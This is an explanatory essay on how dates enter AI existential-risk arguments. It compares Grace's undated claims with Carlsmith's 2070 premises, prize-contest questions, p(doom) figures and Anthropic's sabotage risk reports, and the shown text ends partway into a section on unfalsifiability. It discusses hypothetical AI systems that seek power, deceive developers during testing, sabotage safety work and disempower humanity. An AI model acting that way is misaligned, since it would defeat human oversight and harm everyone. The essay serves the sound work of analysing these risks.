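# AI existential risk arguments with and without a date

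## Two versions of the argument: Grace's three claims and Carlsmith's six premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual worry is roughly that companies or governments will build machines more capable than people, the machines will pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and humans will lose control of the future. Researchers and philosophers who make this argument leave different steps unstated, so examining it requires writing the steps down first. A reconstruction does this by restating the informal argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, so that a reader who rejects the conclusion can point to the premise they think is false.

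Some versions of the argument are timeless, with premises about what happens if people build advanced AI, whenever that is. Others are dated, with premises that have to come true by a stated year. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined a timeless version in three claims ("x-risk" means existential risk). Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a dated version with six premises that have to come true by 2070, and assigned a probability to each. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

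Grace and Carlsmith are both concerned with more than extinction. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. People might survive such an event but lose nearly everything they could have hoped for.

### Credences and conditional probabilities

A credence is a degree of belief. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so nearly all the probabilities in this debate are credences. In an earlier report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith told readers to treat his probabilities as subjective levels of confidence, not objective frequencies. He describes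 the 2021 figures as subjective too, and as unstable.

The probability of B given A, which mathematicians write P(B | A), is how likely B is on the supposition that A is true. Suppose a parent gives a 10% chance to heavy snow tonight, and a 90% chance to the school closing tomorrow if the snow comes. The chance of both is then 9%, by the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The 90% doesn't indicate how likely the bad weather is, and a parent could give the same figure in July. The 9% isn't the total chance that the school closes, since the boiler might fail on a clear night. The same rule applies to a longer chain of premises. Each premise gets a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that every premise is true.

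### Three claims that begin with "if"

Grace wrote her outline in order to criticise it. Her post opens by announcing a list of holes in the basic case, and she drew the case itself from reading and from "countless conversations" with people who worry about AI risk. By a superhuman system she means one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her three claims, slightly reworded, are these:

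- **I.** If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
- **II.** If people build goal-directed superhuman AI systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights".
- **III.** If the goals of most such systems are bad, humanity can very probably expect a bad future, because the systems, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of it from humans.

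Grace gives three reasons for claim I. First, goal-directed behaviour is worth money, because a customer can give such a system an objective and let it work out the steps, whereas a tool would need a person to plan them. Second, training might produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intended to make one. Third, according to what people in the field call coherence arguments, a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent, so a little goal-directedness may grow into more.

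The argument for claim II starts with the difficulty of finding a goal that is both useful and safe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals for a machine. Getting them slightly wrong could be disastrous, on this view, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control over resources, and because a future shaped by nearly human values might be worth almost nothing to humans. Useful goals that are terrible in the long run are easy to find. For example, a system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue could make the company rich for some time before the system had the means to do serious harm. Even with an acceptable goal, developers have no known way to give a trained system that goal and no other.

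Claim III requires only one of two routes to be possible. On the fast route, a superhuman system destroys humanity through extraordinary technology or strategy, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI repeatedly improves itself. On the slow route, AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they are cleverer than the people they compete with.

Together, the claims imply that if people build superhuman AI, the future will probably be bad. That "probably" could be weak, because if each of the three hedges meant 80%, they would combine to about 51%. Grace gives no numbers for the hedges or for the whole argument. She also doesn't claim that anyone will build superhuman AI, and her outline mentions no year.

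At the end of the post, Grace guessed that enough of the open questions might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone could come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". She also noted that a gap she points out in the argument may be one that someone has already filled, or one that she expects someone could fill.

Grace gave a number the following year, in her talk *Will AI end everything?* (Grace, 2023). She recast the argument as a contest over "cognitive labor", the useful thinking that people and machines put towards their goals, and estimated that in 27% of possible worlds more of it would go towards bad futures than good ones. She lowered this to about 18% as the chance of doom by this route, because AI systems with different bad goals would get in one another's way and humans might keep resources other than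 thinking, such as the right to own money. Her overall probability of doom was 19%, again with no date attached. She told the audience not to pay the figure much attention, since she might change it the next day.

### Six premises under "By 2070"

Carlsmith's argument concerns a kind of AI that he defines himself, the APS system. The letters stand for three properties.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together.

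*Agentic planning* means that a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat does not do this. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself qualify a language model, because the model may do so without pursuing any objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, plans ahead, but its model covers only the board. An APS system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

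He deliberately made this definition easy to meet. Some systems that meet it might pose little threat, so meeting it is closer to a necessary condition for danger than to a sufficient one.

The six premises all stand under the heading "By 2070", and each after the first supposes that the earlier ones are true. With his 2021 credences and the main considerations behind them, they are:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. **65%.** This is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He spends little time defending it and invites readers to substitute their own.
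2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. **80%.** Planning and strategic awareness look useful for many valuable tasks. The remaining 20% is mostly the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work without them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. **40%.** Controlling the objectives of a trained system seems hard to him. Yet he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system is actively deceiving its developers.
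4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. **65%.** He expects smaller accidents to come first as warnings. He also expects some developers to be careless and international coordination to be poor.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. **40%.** A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a long way from the end of human control.
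6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. **95%.** He admits to not having thought about this one very much.

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The running product is 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 14% after the fourth and 5.4% after the fifth, and it hardly changes after the last.

Carlsmith regards the 5% as a lower bound on the probability of this type of catastrophe, because AI systems might seize power before 2070 in a way that breaks one of the premises. For instance, people might deploy dangerous systems that did not even look attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations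 he had in mind.

The number of premises can also bias the estimate. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra one tends to lower the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much more difficult to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). That gives 4.6%, which he again reports as about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he does not think the exercise removes much of the bias.

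In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate for 2070 had risen to above 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell from the note whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or had become more pessimistic about what they would do.

### The two side by side

| Carlsmith (2021) | Grace (2022) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The date: "By 2070" | No counterpart | Her claims have no deadline |
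| Premise 1: APS systems become feasible | No counterpart; the building of superhuman AI is only a supposition | He asserts arrival and gives it a probability |
| Definition of APS: the system plans in pursuit of objectives | Claim I: superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed | He defines the systems this way; she lists reasons to expect it |
| Premise 2: strong incentives to build APS systems | No counterpart as a claim | The economic value of goal-directed AI is one of her reasons for claim I |
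| Premise 3: safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous, attractive ones | Claim II: the systems' goals will probably be bad | He asks whether they would seek power; she asks what outcomes they want |
| Premises 4 and 5: power-seeking does great damage, then disempowers humanity | Claim III: the systems could take the future from humans | He separates a costly failure from a total one |
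| Premise 6: disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Parts of claims II and III: the outcome is as bad as an empty universe | He treats the badness of the outcome as a separate question |

Carlsmith's list would differ in substance from Grace's even without "By 2070". An APS system may fall well short of superhuman ability in most fields, and a system can seek power in some situations without having a goal as bleak as an empty universe.

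The arrival premise can also be stated without a date. The slides for Grace's 2023 talk give "There will be very smart AI" as the first step, with no year. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a fuller version from 2024 that Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, assumes that humanity will develop superhuman AI "at some point". It also assumes that nobody will take special action to reduce the risk, so its conclusion is about what happens by default. Carlsmith doesn't make this second assumption, and his credences already allow for regulation, product recalls and frightened governments.

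Grace has also answered a dated version of the question. The deadline in Young's interview with her, *AI Probability Trees*, is 2040, and the first question is whether AI tools will by then let a civil service department run with a hundredth of its staff. She gave that 50%. She then gave 70% to AI agents controlling most resources, 90% to their achieving their goals and 50% to those goals being bad. After a small deduction for policies that slow AI down, Young's tree gives a 15% chance of doom. Her undated figure is 19%, but the similarity is weak evidence that the deadline made little difference to her. She had first put the chance of bad goals at 25%, which would have given about 7%, and doubled it because the results looked too low.

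Carlsmith presents his premises as one articulation of a "core argument" that others had made before him, and says the main reasoning does not require the systems to appear within any particular period. He chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer. If the year is only a detail, he and Grace are describing the same danger. But someone who expects no APS systems before 2150 can accept all three of Grace's claims and still reject Carlsmith's first premise, so it is unclear whether these are two versions of one argument or two different arguments.

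## Where a date can enter the argument

Carlsmith's list begins with "By 2070", which sets a deadline both for APS systems to become feasible and for the catastrophe. The date also limits how much people can have learned about controlling such systems before they need that knowledge. Other authors date only one of these things, so two estimates that both mention 2070 may be answers to different questions.

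A time index is the part of a claim that fixes when, or by when, the claim has to be true. Suppose three engineers are worried about a dam. One says that the government will build it by 2030. Another says that if the dam is built, the valley below will flood by 2050. The third says that a dam made with today's concrete would crack. The first dates the construction, the second dates the flood, and the third dates the state of engineering. Any one of the engineers could be right while the others are wrong.

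In arguments about AI, a date can attach to the arrival of the AI, to the catastrophe, or to the knowledge and technology that the author assumes people will have. The assumption about knowledge is easy to overlook because authors usually state it in the present tense, without a year. Grace's second claim, for example, rests partly on nobody knowing how to specify human goals for a machine. That was true in 2022, but if somebody worked out how to do it in 2035, this reason for believing the claim would no longer hold.

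### No date, or one deadline for everything

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument for an intelligence explosion. One of his premises, "If there is AI+, there will be AI++", is undated. AI+ means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ means AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The truth of the premise doesn't depend on whether AI+ arrives in 2030, in 2300 or never. Grace's three claims don't depend on a date either.

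Carlsmith's 2070 deadline applies to every step of his argument. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to his premises used a version that repeats the deadline in each one, so even the premise about disempowerment begins "By 2070, and conditional on" the earlier premises. If a company built an APS system in 2068 and humanity lost control in 2075, that would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith's 5% estimate would not include it.

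The deadline also leaves less time for each later step. If APS systems became feasible only in 2065, people would have to deploy them, the systems would have to cause a trillion dollars of damage, and humanity would have to lose control of the world, all within the five years before 2070. A forecaster who expects this to take twenty years should give the later premises a low probability in that case, however dangerous they think the systems are.

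### A dated condition with an undated outcome

In September 2022 the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed the fund's positions so that entrants could challenge them. The main position was a 15% chance, conditional on "AGI being developed by 2070", that humanity "will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because it lost control of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour. Nick Beckstead wrote in a footnote that the figures were his own and not necessarily those of the team or its funders.

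The proposition sets a deadline for the condition but not for the catastrophe, and none of the post's four footnotes supplies one. According to one footnote, the probabilities are betting odds the authors would consider fair. But without a deadline for the catastrophe, an optimist could never collect on such a bet, even if AGI arrived in 2060 and all went well.

Beckstead also gave a 20% chance of AGI by January 1, 2043 and a 60% chance by January 1, 2100. Those dates apply only to AGI's arrival. The 15% is for AGI that arrives by 2070, and he might well think that AGI arriving in 2095 would be more or less dangerous. Multiplying the 60% by the 15% to get 9% therefore doesn't necessarily give his overall risk.

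FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy ran a successor in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) kept the same structure in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Their second question asked for the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity "will suffer an existential catastrophe" through loss of control over an AGI system. It again set no deadline for the catastrophe. The Open Philanthropy employees on the judging panel gave answers from about 5% to about 50%. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges were to reward essays that changed their beliefs about AGI by 2043 or about "the threat that AGI systems might pose", with no period given for the threat.

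A reader called Mitchell Reynolds noticed the gap and asked under the announcement whether each entrant should define a timeframe for "will suffer". He said that he planned to stop at the end of the century, and doubted that the judges cared about an AGI deployed by 2070 that turns on people in 2500. Nobody in the thread answered him.

The choice of whether to set a deadline could have affected who won money. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. Suppose an entrant believed that, given AGI by 2070, there was a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe ever. They would be arguing for a figure below the 7% threshold if the deadline was 2100, but arguing that 15% was too low if there was no deadline. Some of the spread in the Open Philanthropy panel's estimates may have a similar cause, although the panellists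 were anonymous and the announcement gives only the highest and lowest estimates.

These questions differ even in what must happen by the deadline. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that APS systems become feasible, while both contests required somebody to develop AGI. Under the Future Fund's definition, AI that causes human extinction automatically counts as AGI, even if it never transforms the economy first. The arrival of AGI and the catastrophe could then be the same event, so a 2070 deadline for one would also be a deadline for the other.

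### Vague dates

Some authors date the argument with a phrase instead of a year. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), written for AI Impacts, assesses the evidence for an argument closely related to Carlsmith's, and its appendix sets the two versions side by side. Where Carlsmith writes "By 2070", Hadshar's premise is that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future".

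Her rewording makes the date less precise and also moves it. In her version, the date applies only to the first part of the argument, that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk. The later parts, that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, seek power and disempower humanity, have no date. Her version is therefore more like the contest questions than the argument it paraphrases. This matters little to her findings, since she was reviewing evidence about misalignment and power-seeking, not timelines, but it would matter to anyone who attached Carlsmith's 5% to her wording.

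Chalmers used vague phrases too, but defined them. He began with an undated argument: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+ there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. He then split the argument into smaller steps and added timing. In the expanded version, human-level AI comes "before long", AI+ comes "soon after" that, and AI++ "soon after" AI+, so that AI++ comes "before too long". Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The phrases have these meanings:

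- "before long" means within centuries;
- "soon after" means within decades;
- "before too long" means the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, which he treats as still roughly "within centuries".

Chalmers considered the precise values unimportant. He chose centuries to be cautious, because earlier writers had predicted much shorter times. The statistician I. J. Good, for instance, had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at over one-half. His paper therefore contains an undated argument, a vaguely dated one, and a calendar estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

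A wide enough window can make a prediction uncontroversial. In *When Is "Soon"?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared Chalmers's "within centuries" with the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In one of these, a harmless-looking machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson accepted that civilisation would vastly increase its mental capacities within centuries, but he based this on extrapolating historical trends, so he could agree with Chalmers's conclusion without believing in anything like Yudkowsky's scenario.

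### Deadlines counted from an event

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, posted his probabilities for various kinds of "doom". Several of them cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whenever that is. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within that period, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time.

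The 46% consists of 22 points for AI takeover, 9 for extinction without a takeover, and 15 for other disasters during a time of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia. The takeover figure includes a 7% chance that AI built by humans behaves well but builds smarter AI, which takes over "some day further down the line". That phrase has no ten-year limit, though Christiano counted the 7% towards a ten-year total. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he expected almost all takeovers to come within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the chance with that limit from the chance without it. He had already asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

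An event-based deadline lets someone with no idea when powerful AI will arrive still say how quickly they expect things to go wrong afterwards. But converting that estimate into a calendar forecast requires a probability distribution over arrival dates. If people built powerful AI in 2045 and most of humanity died nine years later, this would count towards Christiano's 20% but not towards a forecast for 2050.

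Christiano's replies also show how much a forecast can depend on the state of the world that the forecaster assumes. In his list, which allows for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, he gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over. He said the figure would be more like 50% if nobody made any such effort. If that neglect continued indefinitely, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define, but the difference between 15% and 50% does not depend on when the AI arrives or how long anyone waits for the catastrophe.

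### Claims about present systems

AI companies now publish risk assessments that cover particular models, often with a cut-off date. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had deployed "as of Summer 2025". They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to "later catastrophic outcomes". The date limits which models the assessment covers but not when the harm occurs, since a model could, for example, weaken a safety project in 2025 in a way that leads to disaster many years later.

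Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July 15, 2026, including one that the company used only internally. In it, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

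That reason won't necessarily apply to the next model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models get bigger. A second review, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, also limits its reassurance to the models it assessed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low", but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

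In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was an internal reviewer of the company's 2025 sabotage report, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk. These judgments are consistent because a ten-year forecast covers systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who holds both must think that most of the danger in the coming decade will come from future models.

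### "This century", "eventually" and "p(doom)"

"This century" means by the end of 2100, but it is often unclear which event is supposed to happen by then. Someone who warns of "existential risk from AI this century" may mean that the catastrophe will come by 2100, or only that the AI will arrive by then and put humanity on a course to disaster. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that AI was the development "most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century". Such a change could happen in 2090 and lead to catastrophe in 2150.

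A period counted from the day of writing gives a calendar deadline only if readers know when the author wrote. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated a 1–10% risk of a severe, possibly existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence "within the next 100 years". That period ends in 2117, well after "this century" does. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. Anyone who repeats either figure in 2030 without its original date moves the deadline later.

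"Eventually" means that something will happen but allows it any amount of time. "People will eventually build superhuman AI" is therefore still a prediction, which separates it from Grace's claims and from the supposition "if people build superhuman AI". Someone who thinks that civilisation will permanently ban the technology can accept the supposition but must reject the prediction. Chalmers's original first premise, "There will be AI+", is the same kind of prediction, though it doesn't mention time, and so is AI Impacts' assumption of superhuman AI "at some point".

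The hardest phrase to classify is "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI will lead to disaster. If no period is stated, it might mean doom at any time, in the speaker's lifetime or soon after AGI. The probability may or may not be conditional on somebody building the AI. "Doom" might mean extinction or just a takeover. Christiano's list includes probabilities of 20%, 22% and 46%, any of which could be called his p(doom).

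Christiano wrote the list largely because people had misunderstood some numbers he gave on a podcast. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* is an example of how this can happen. Its headline attributes a 50% chance of doom to one of ChatGPT's creators, with no period or condition. In the article, Christiano says the chance rises to perhaps 50/50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". He also mentions a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. A reader who saw only the headline could easily take 50% as his estimate for such a takeover.

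Sometimes a speaker says enough to clarify what they mean by p(doom). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the *Doom Debates* podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. If both figures concern AI, extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of his p(doom). That is a strong, specific view about timing, which readers couldn't infer from the 12% alone. Without a second figure like this, it is sensible to leave a p(doom) unclassified until the speaker explains it.

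### One forecaster, several answers

Invented numbers can show how far the answers may differ when the beliefs behind them stay the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that dangerous AI arrives in 2040, a 20% chance that it arrives in 2090 and a 20% chance that it never arrives. If it arrives in 2040, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% by 2050, 20% by 2070 and 30% ever. If it arrives in 2090, she expects people to be better prepared, so she puts the chance at 4% within ten years and 10% ever.

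| What someone asks her | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If people ever build this AI, will catastrophe ever follow? | 25% |
| Will the AI arrive and cause a catastrophe by 2070? | 12% |
| If it arrives by 2070, will catastrophe ever follow? | 30% |
| Will it cause a catastrophe in the not-too-distant future? | About 7% if that means by 2050; 12% if it means by 2070 |
| If it arrives, will catastrophe follow within ten years? | 10% |
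| How likely are the AI systems of 2026 to cause a catastrophe? | Close to 0% |
| What is your p(doom)? | 20%, if that means ever and allows for the AI never arriving |

The 20% in the last row is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10. Dividing it by 0.8, the chance that the AI arrives at all, gives the 25% in the first row. The 12% is 0.6 × 0.20, because only an arrival in 2040 leaves time for a catastrophe by 2070. The ten-year answer is (0.6 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.04) ÷ 0.8, or 10%. Her highest answer, 30%, comes from the form of question that the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy used. That form excludes the safer arrival in 2090 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

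## What the argument proves with a date and without one

Grace's three claims imply only that the future will probably be bad if people build superhuman AI. To turn this into a prediction, an author has to add an arrival premise, the claim that people will build such AI. A prediction about 2070 requires two additions.

### Three conclusions and their premises

| Conclusion | Premises it requires |
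|---|---|
| If people build superhuman AI, the future will probably be bad | Grace's claims I, II and III |
| The future will probably be bad | Claims I to III, and: people will almost certainly build superhuman AI at some time |
| The future will probably be bad by 2070 | Claims I to III, and: people will almost certainly build superhuman AI by 2070, early enough for the bad outcome to follow by 2070 as well |

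Without the speed requirement in the bottom row, the bad outcome would have no deadline, as in the two prize contests. On Grace's slow route, it could come generations after 2070. Grace similarly writes that it is unclear whether the pressures that might make AI systems goal-directed will cause disaster "within a particular time" until somebody measures how strong those pressures are.

The arrival premises have to be close to certain because each added premise lowers the probability of the conclusion. Grace's claims yield 51% if each hedge means 80%. If people have a 90% chance of ever building superhuman AI, the chance that they build it and the future is bad falls to 46%, which is too low for "probably". With a 65% chance of building it by 2070, the figure is 33%, before subtracting catastrophes that come after 2070. (This assumes that early and late arrivals are equally dangerous, which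 is disputed.) So a person can consistently believe that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous and that a disaster by 2070 is unlikely.

Some defenders of the argument supply the missing premise. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some are able to disempower humanity. One reason is that people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. Another is that competition makes ordinary aims harder. For example, winning an election takes more skill once the other party has an AI placing its advertisements. They think the tasks people set will eventually be harder than taking over the world.

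They set aside when the catastrophe would happen and exactly how likely it is, and ask whether humanity ever reaches a lasting state of safety. Their conclusion is still conditional, though the condition differs from Grace's. They think catastrophe will probably come eventually if AI development continues without big advances in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

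### What 2070 does in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith says his main arguments do not require APS systems to arrive in any particular period, and logically he is right. Without "By 2070," each premise on his list still assumes the earlier ones, and the six together still imply an existential catastrophe. But the probabilities change. His first premise could come true at any time in the future, so its probability should be at least the 65% he gave it for 2070.

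In the background section, before the premises, Carlsmith makes his own undated claim that people will probably be able, at some point, to create agents that match or exceed humans at planning, learning and communicating, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption intervenes. The same section summarises the general worry in two sentences, also without a year: intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Carlsmith then uses the six premises to turn this worry into a forecast.

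Carlsmith wanted a date that many readers could expect to live to see. Nothing about AI research singles out 2070, and 2065 would have worked as well.

He does mention that timing matters to the substance in one way, by affecting how much evidence present-day systems and conditions provide about future risks. An experiment on a language model from 2026 probably reveals more about the systems of 2030 than about those of 2150, which may work in some way nobody has thought of. Dropping the deadline therefore makes the first premise more probable but may leave less evidence for judging the later ones.

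### Predicting what without predicting when

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim with no date. "It" is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at thinking. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". The title omits this condition, which depends on what people know and could stop holding in any year.

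Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's blog post about their book, quotes two of their examples. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube put into hot water will melt, but nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

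They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive because the date is a hard call. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but his warning was sound without a date.

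There is plenty of evidence that people are bad at predicting when inventions will arrive. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* reports that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. (The book's website says he predicted a thousand years.) In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. An argument that depended on the 2049 date would have needed rewriting twice, although the forecasters had changed only their estimate of when the AI would arrive.

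Experts may have no special skill at predicting when AI will arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, an analysis of past forecasts, found that expert predictions varied widely and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. It found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, but not for the suspicion that forecasters place AI's arrival just before their own deaths.

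People can leave the date out of the argument and still have a view about it. In a piece written no earlier than October 2024, MIRI said it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived within two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2050, that guess will look poor, but this won't count against the claim about what happens when somebody does build it.

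Readers can easily confuse the argument with a date and the argument without one. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines". They expect superintelligence unless people stop it. But the same review describes their book as a proposal to effectively outlaw AI progress, and there would be no point in outlawing something inevitable.

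So a wrong date does not refute the argument. It is less clear that the outcome of building superintelligence is easy to predict. MIRI claims that scientists have historically been better at predicting whether a technology is feasible, and what it will be like, than when it will arrive. But "everyone dies" is a claim about superintelligence's consequences for the world, and the Wright brothers' success at building an aeroplane does not show that they could foresee the effects of aviation. Szilard's prediction and the ice cube are better comparisons, but both rest on tested physics. Physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory when Szilard gave his warning.

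### What a missed deadline shows

According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By 2011 everyone could see that this was false. If he had said only that building nanotechnology would destroy humanity, the passing years could never have counted against his claim. The reviewer adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

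An undated conditional may be hard to refute even after its condition is met. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence in 2035 and everybody is alive and well in 2045. Unless the people who predicted disaster had said how soon it would follow, they could still reply that it was on its way. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the prediction is never tested.

But when a deadline passes without a catastrophe, the reason matters. Humanity survived 2010 because nobody had built the kind of nanotechnology that Yudkowsky feared. That showed his forecast of progress was wrong, but not whether such machines would be deadly. Carlsmith's argument could fail in the same way. If APS systems are still impossible or unaffordable at the end of 2070, his first premise and his dated conclusion will both be false, however dangerous the systems would have been.

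Carlsmith's 5% estimate would be hard to test. Suppose a reader is undecided between that figure and an optimist's 1%, with 50% confidence in each. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in Carlsmith's figure should fall only to 49%, because both forecasters considered that outcome by far the most likely. If the alternative were a pessimist's 50%, the same outcome would be more informative, raising confidence in the 5% to about 66%. In both cases, the reader would have to wait more than forty years for the result.

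Carlsmith's intermediate premises offer better tests. Suppose companies widely deploy APS systems in 2045 without much effort to make them safe, and after 25 years the systems' power-seeking has caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. That would be evidence against his fourth premise, and also against Grace's undated claims if the systems were superhuman. Forecasters can score their forecasts once a deadline passes, but they would learn little about the danger unless people had built and used the systems.

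### The charge of unfalsifiability

The best-known complaint that the book's case cannot be tested concerns a lack of predictions about weaker AI systems, not the lack of a year. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. The three accept that nobody should have to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligences will do.

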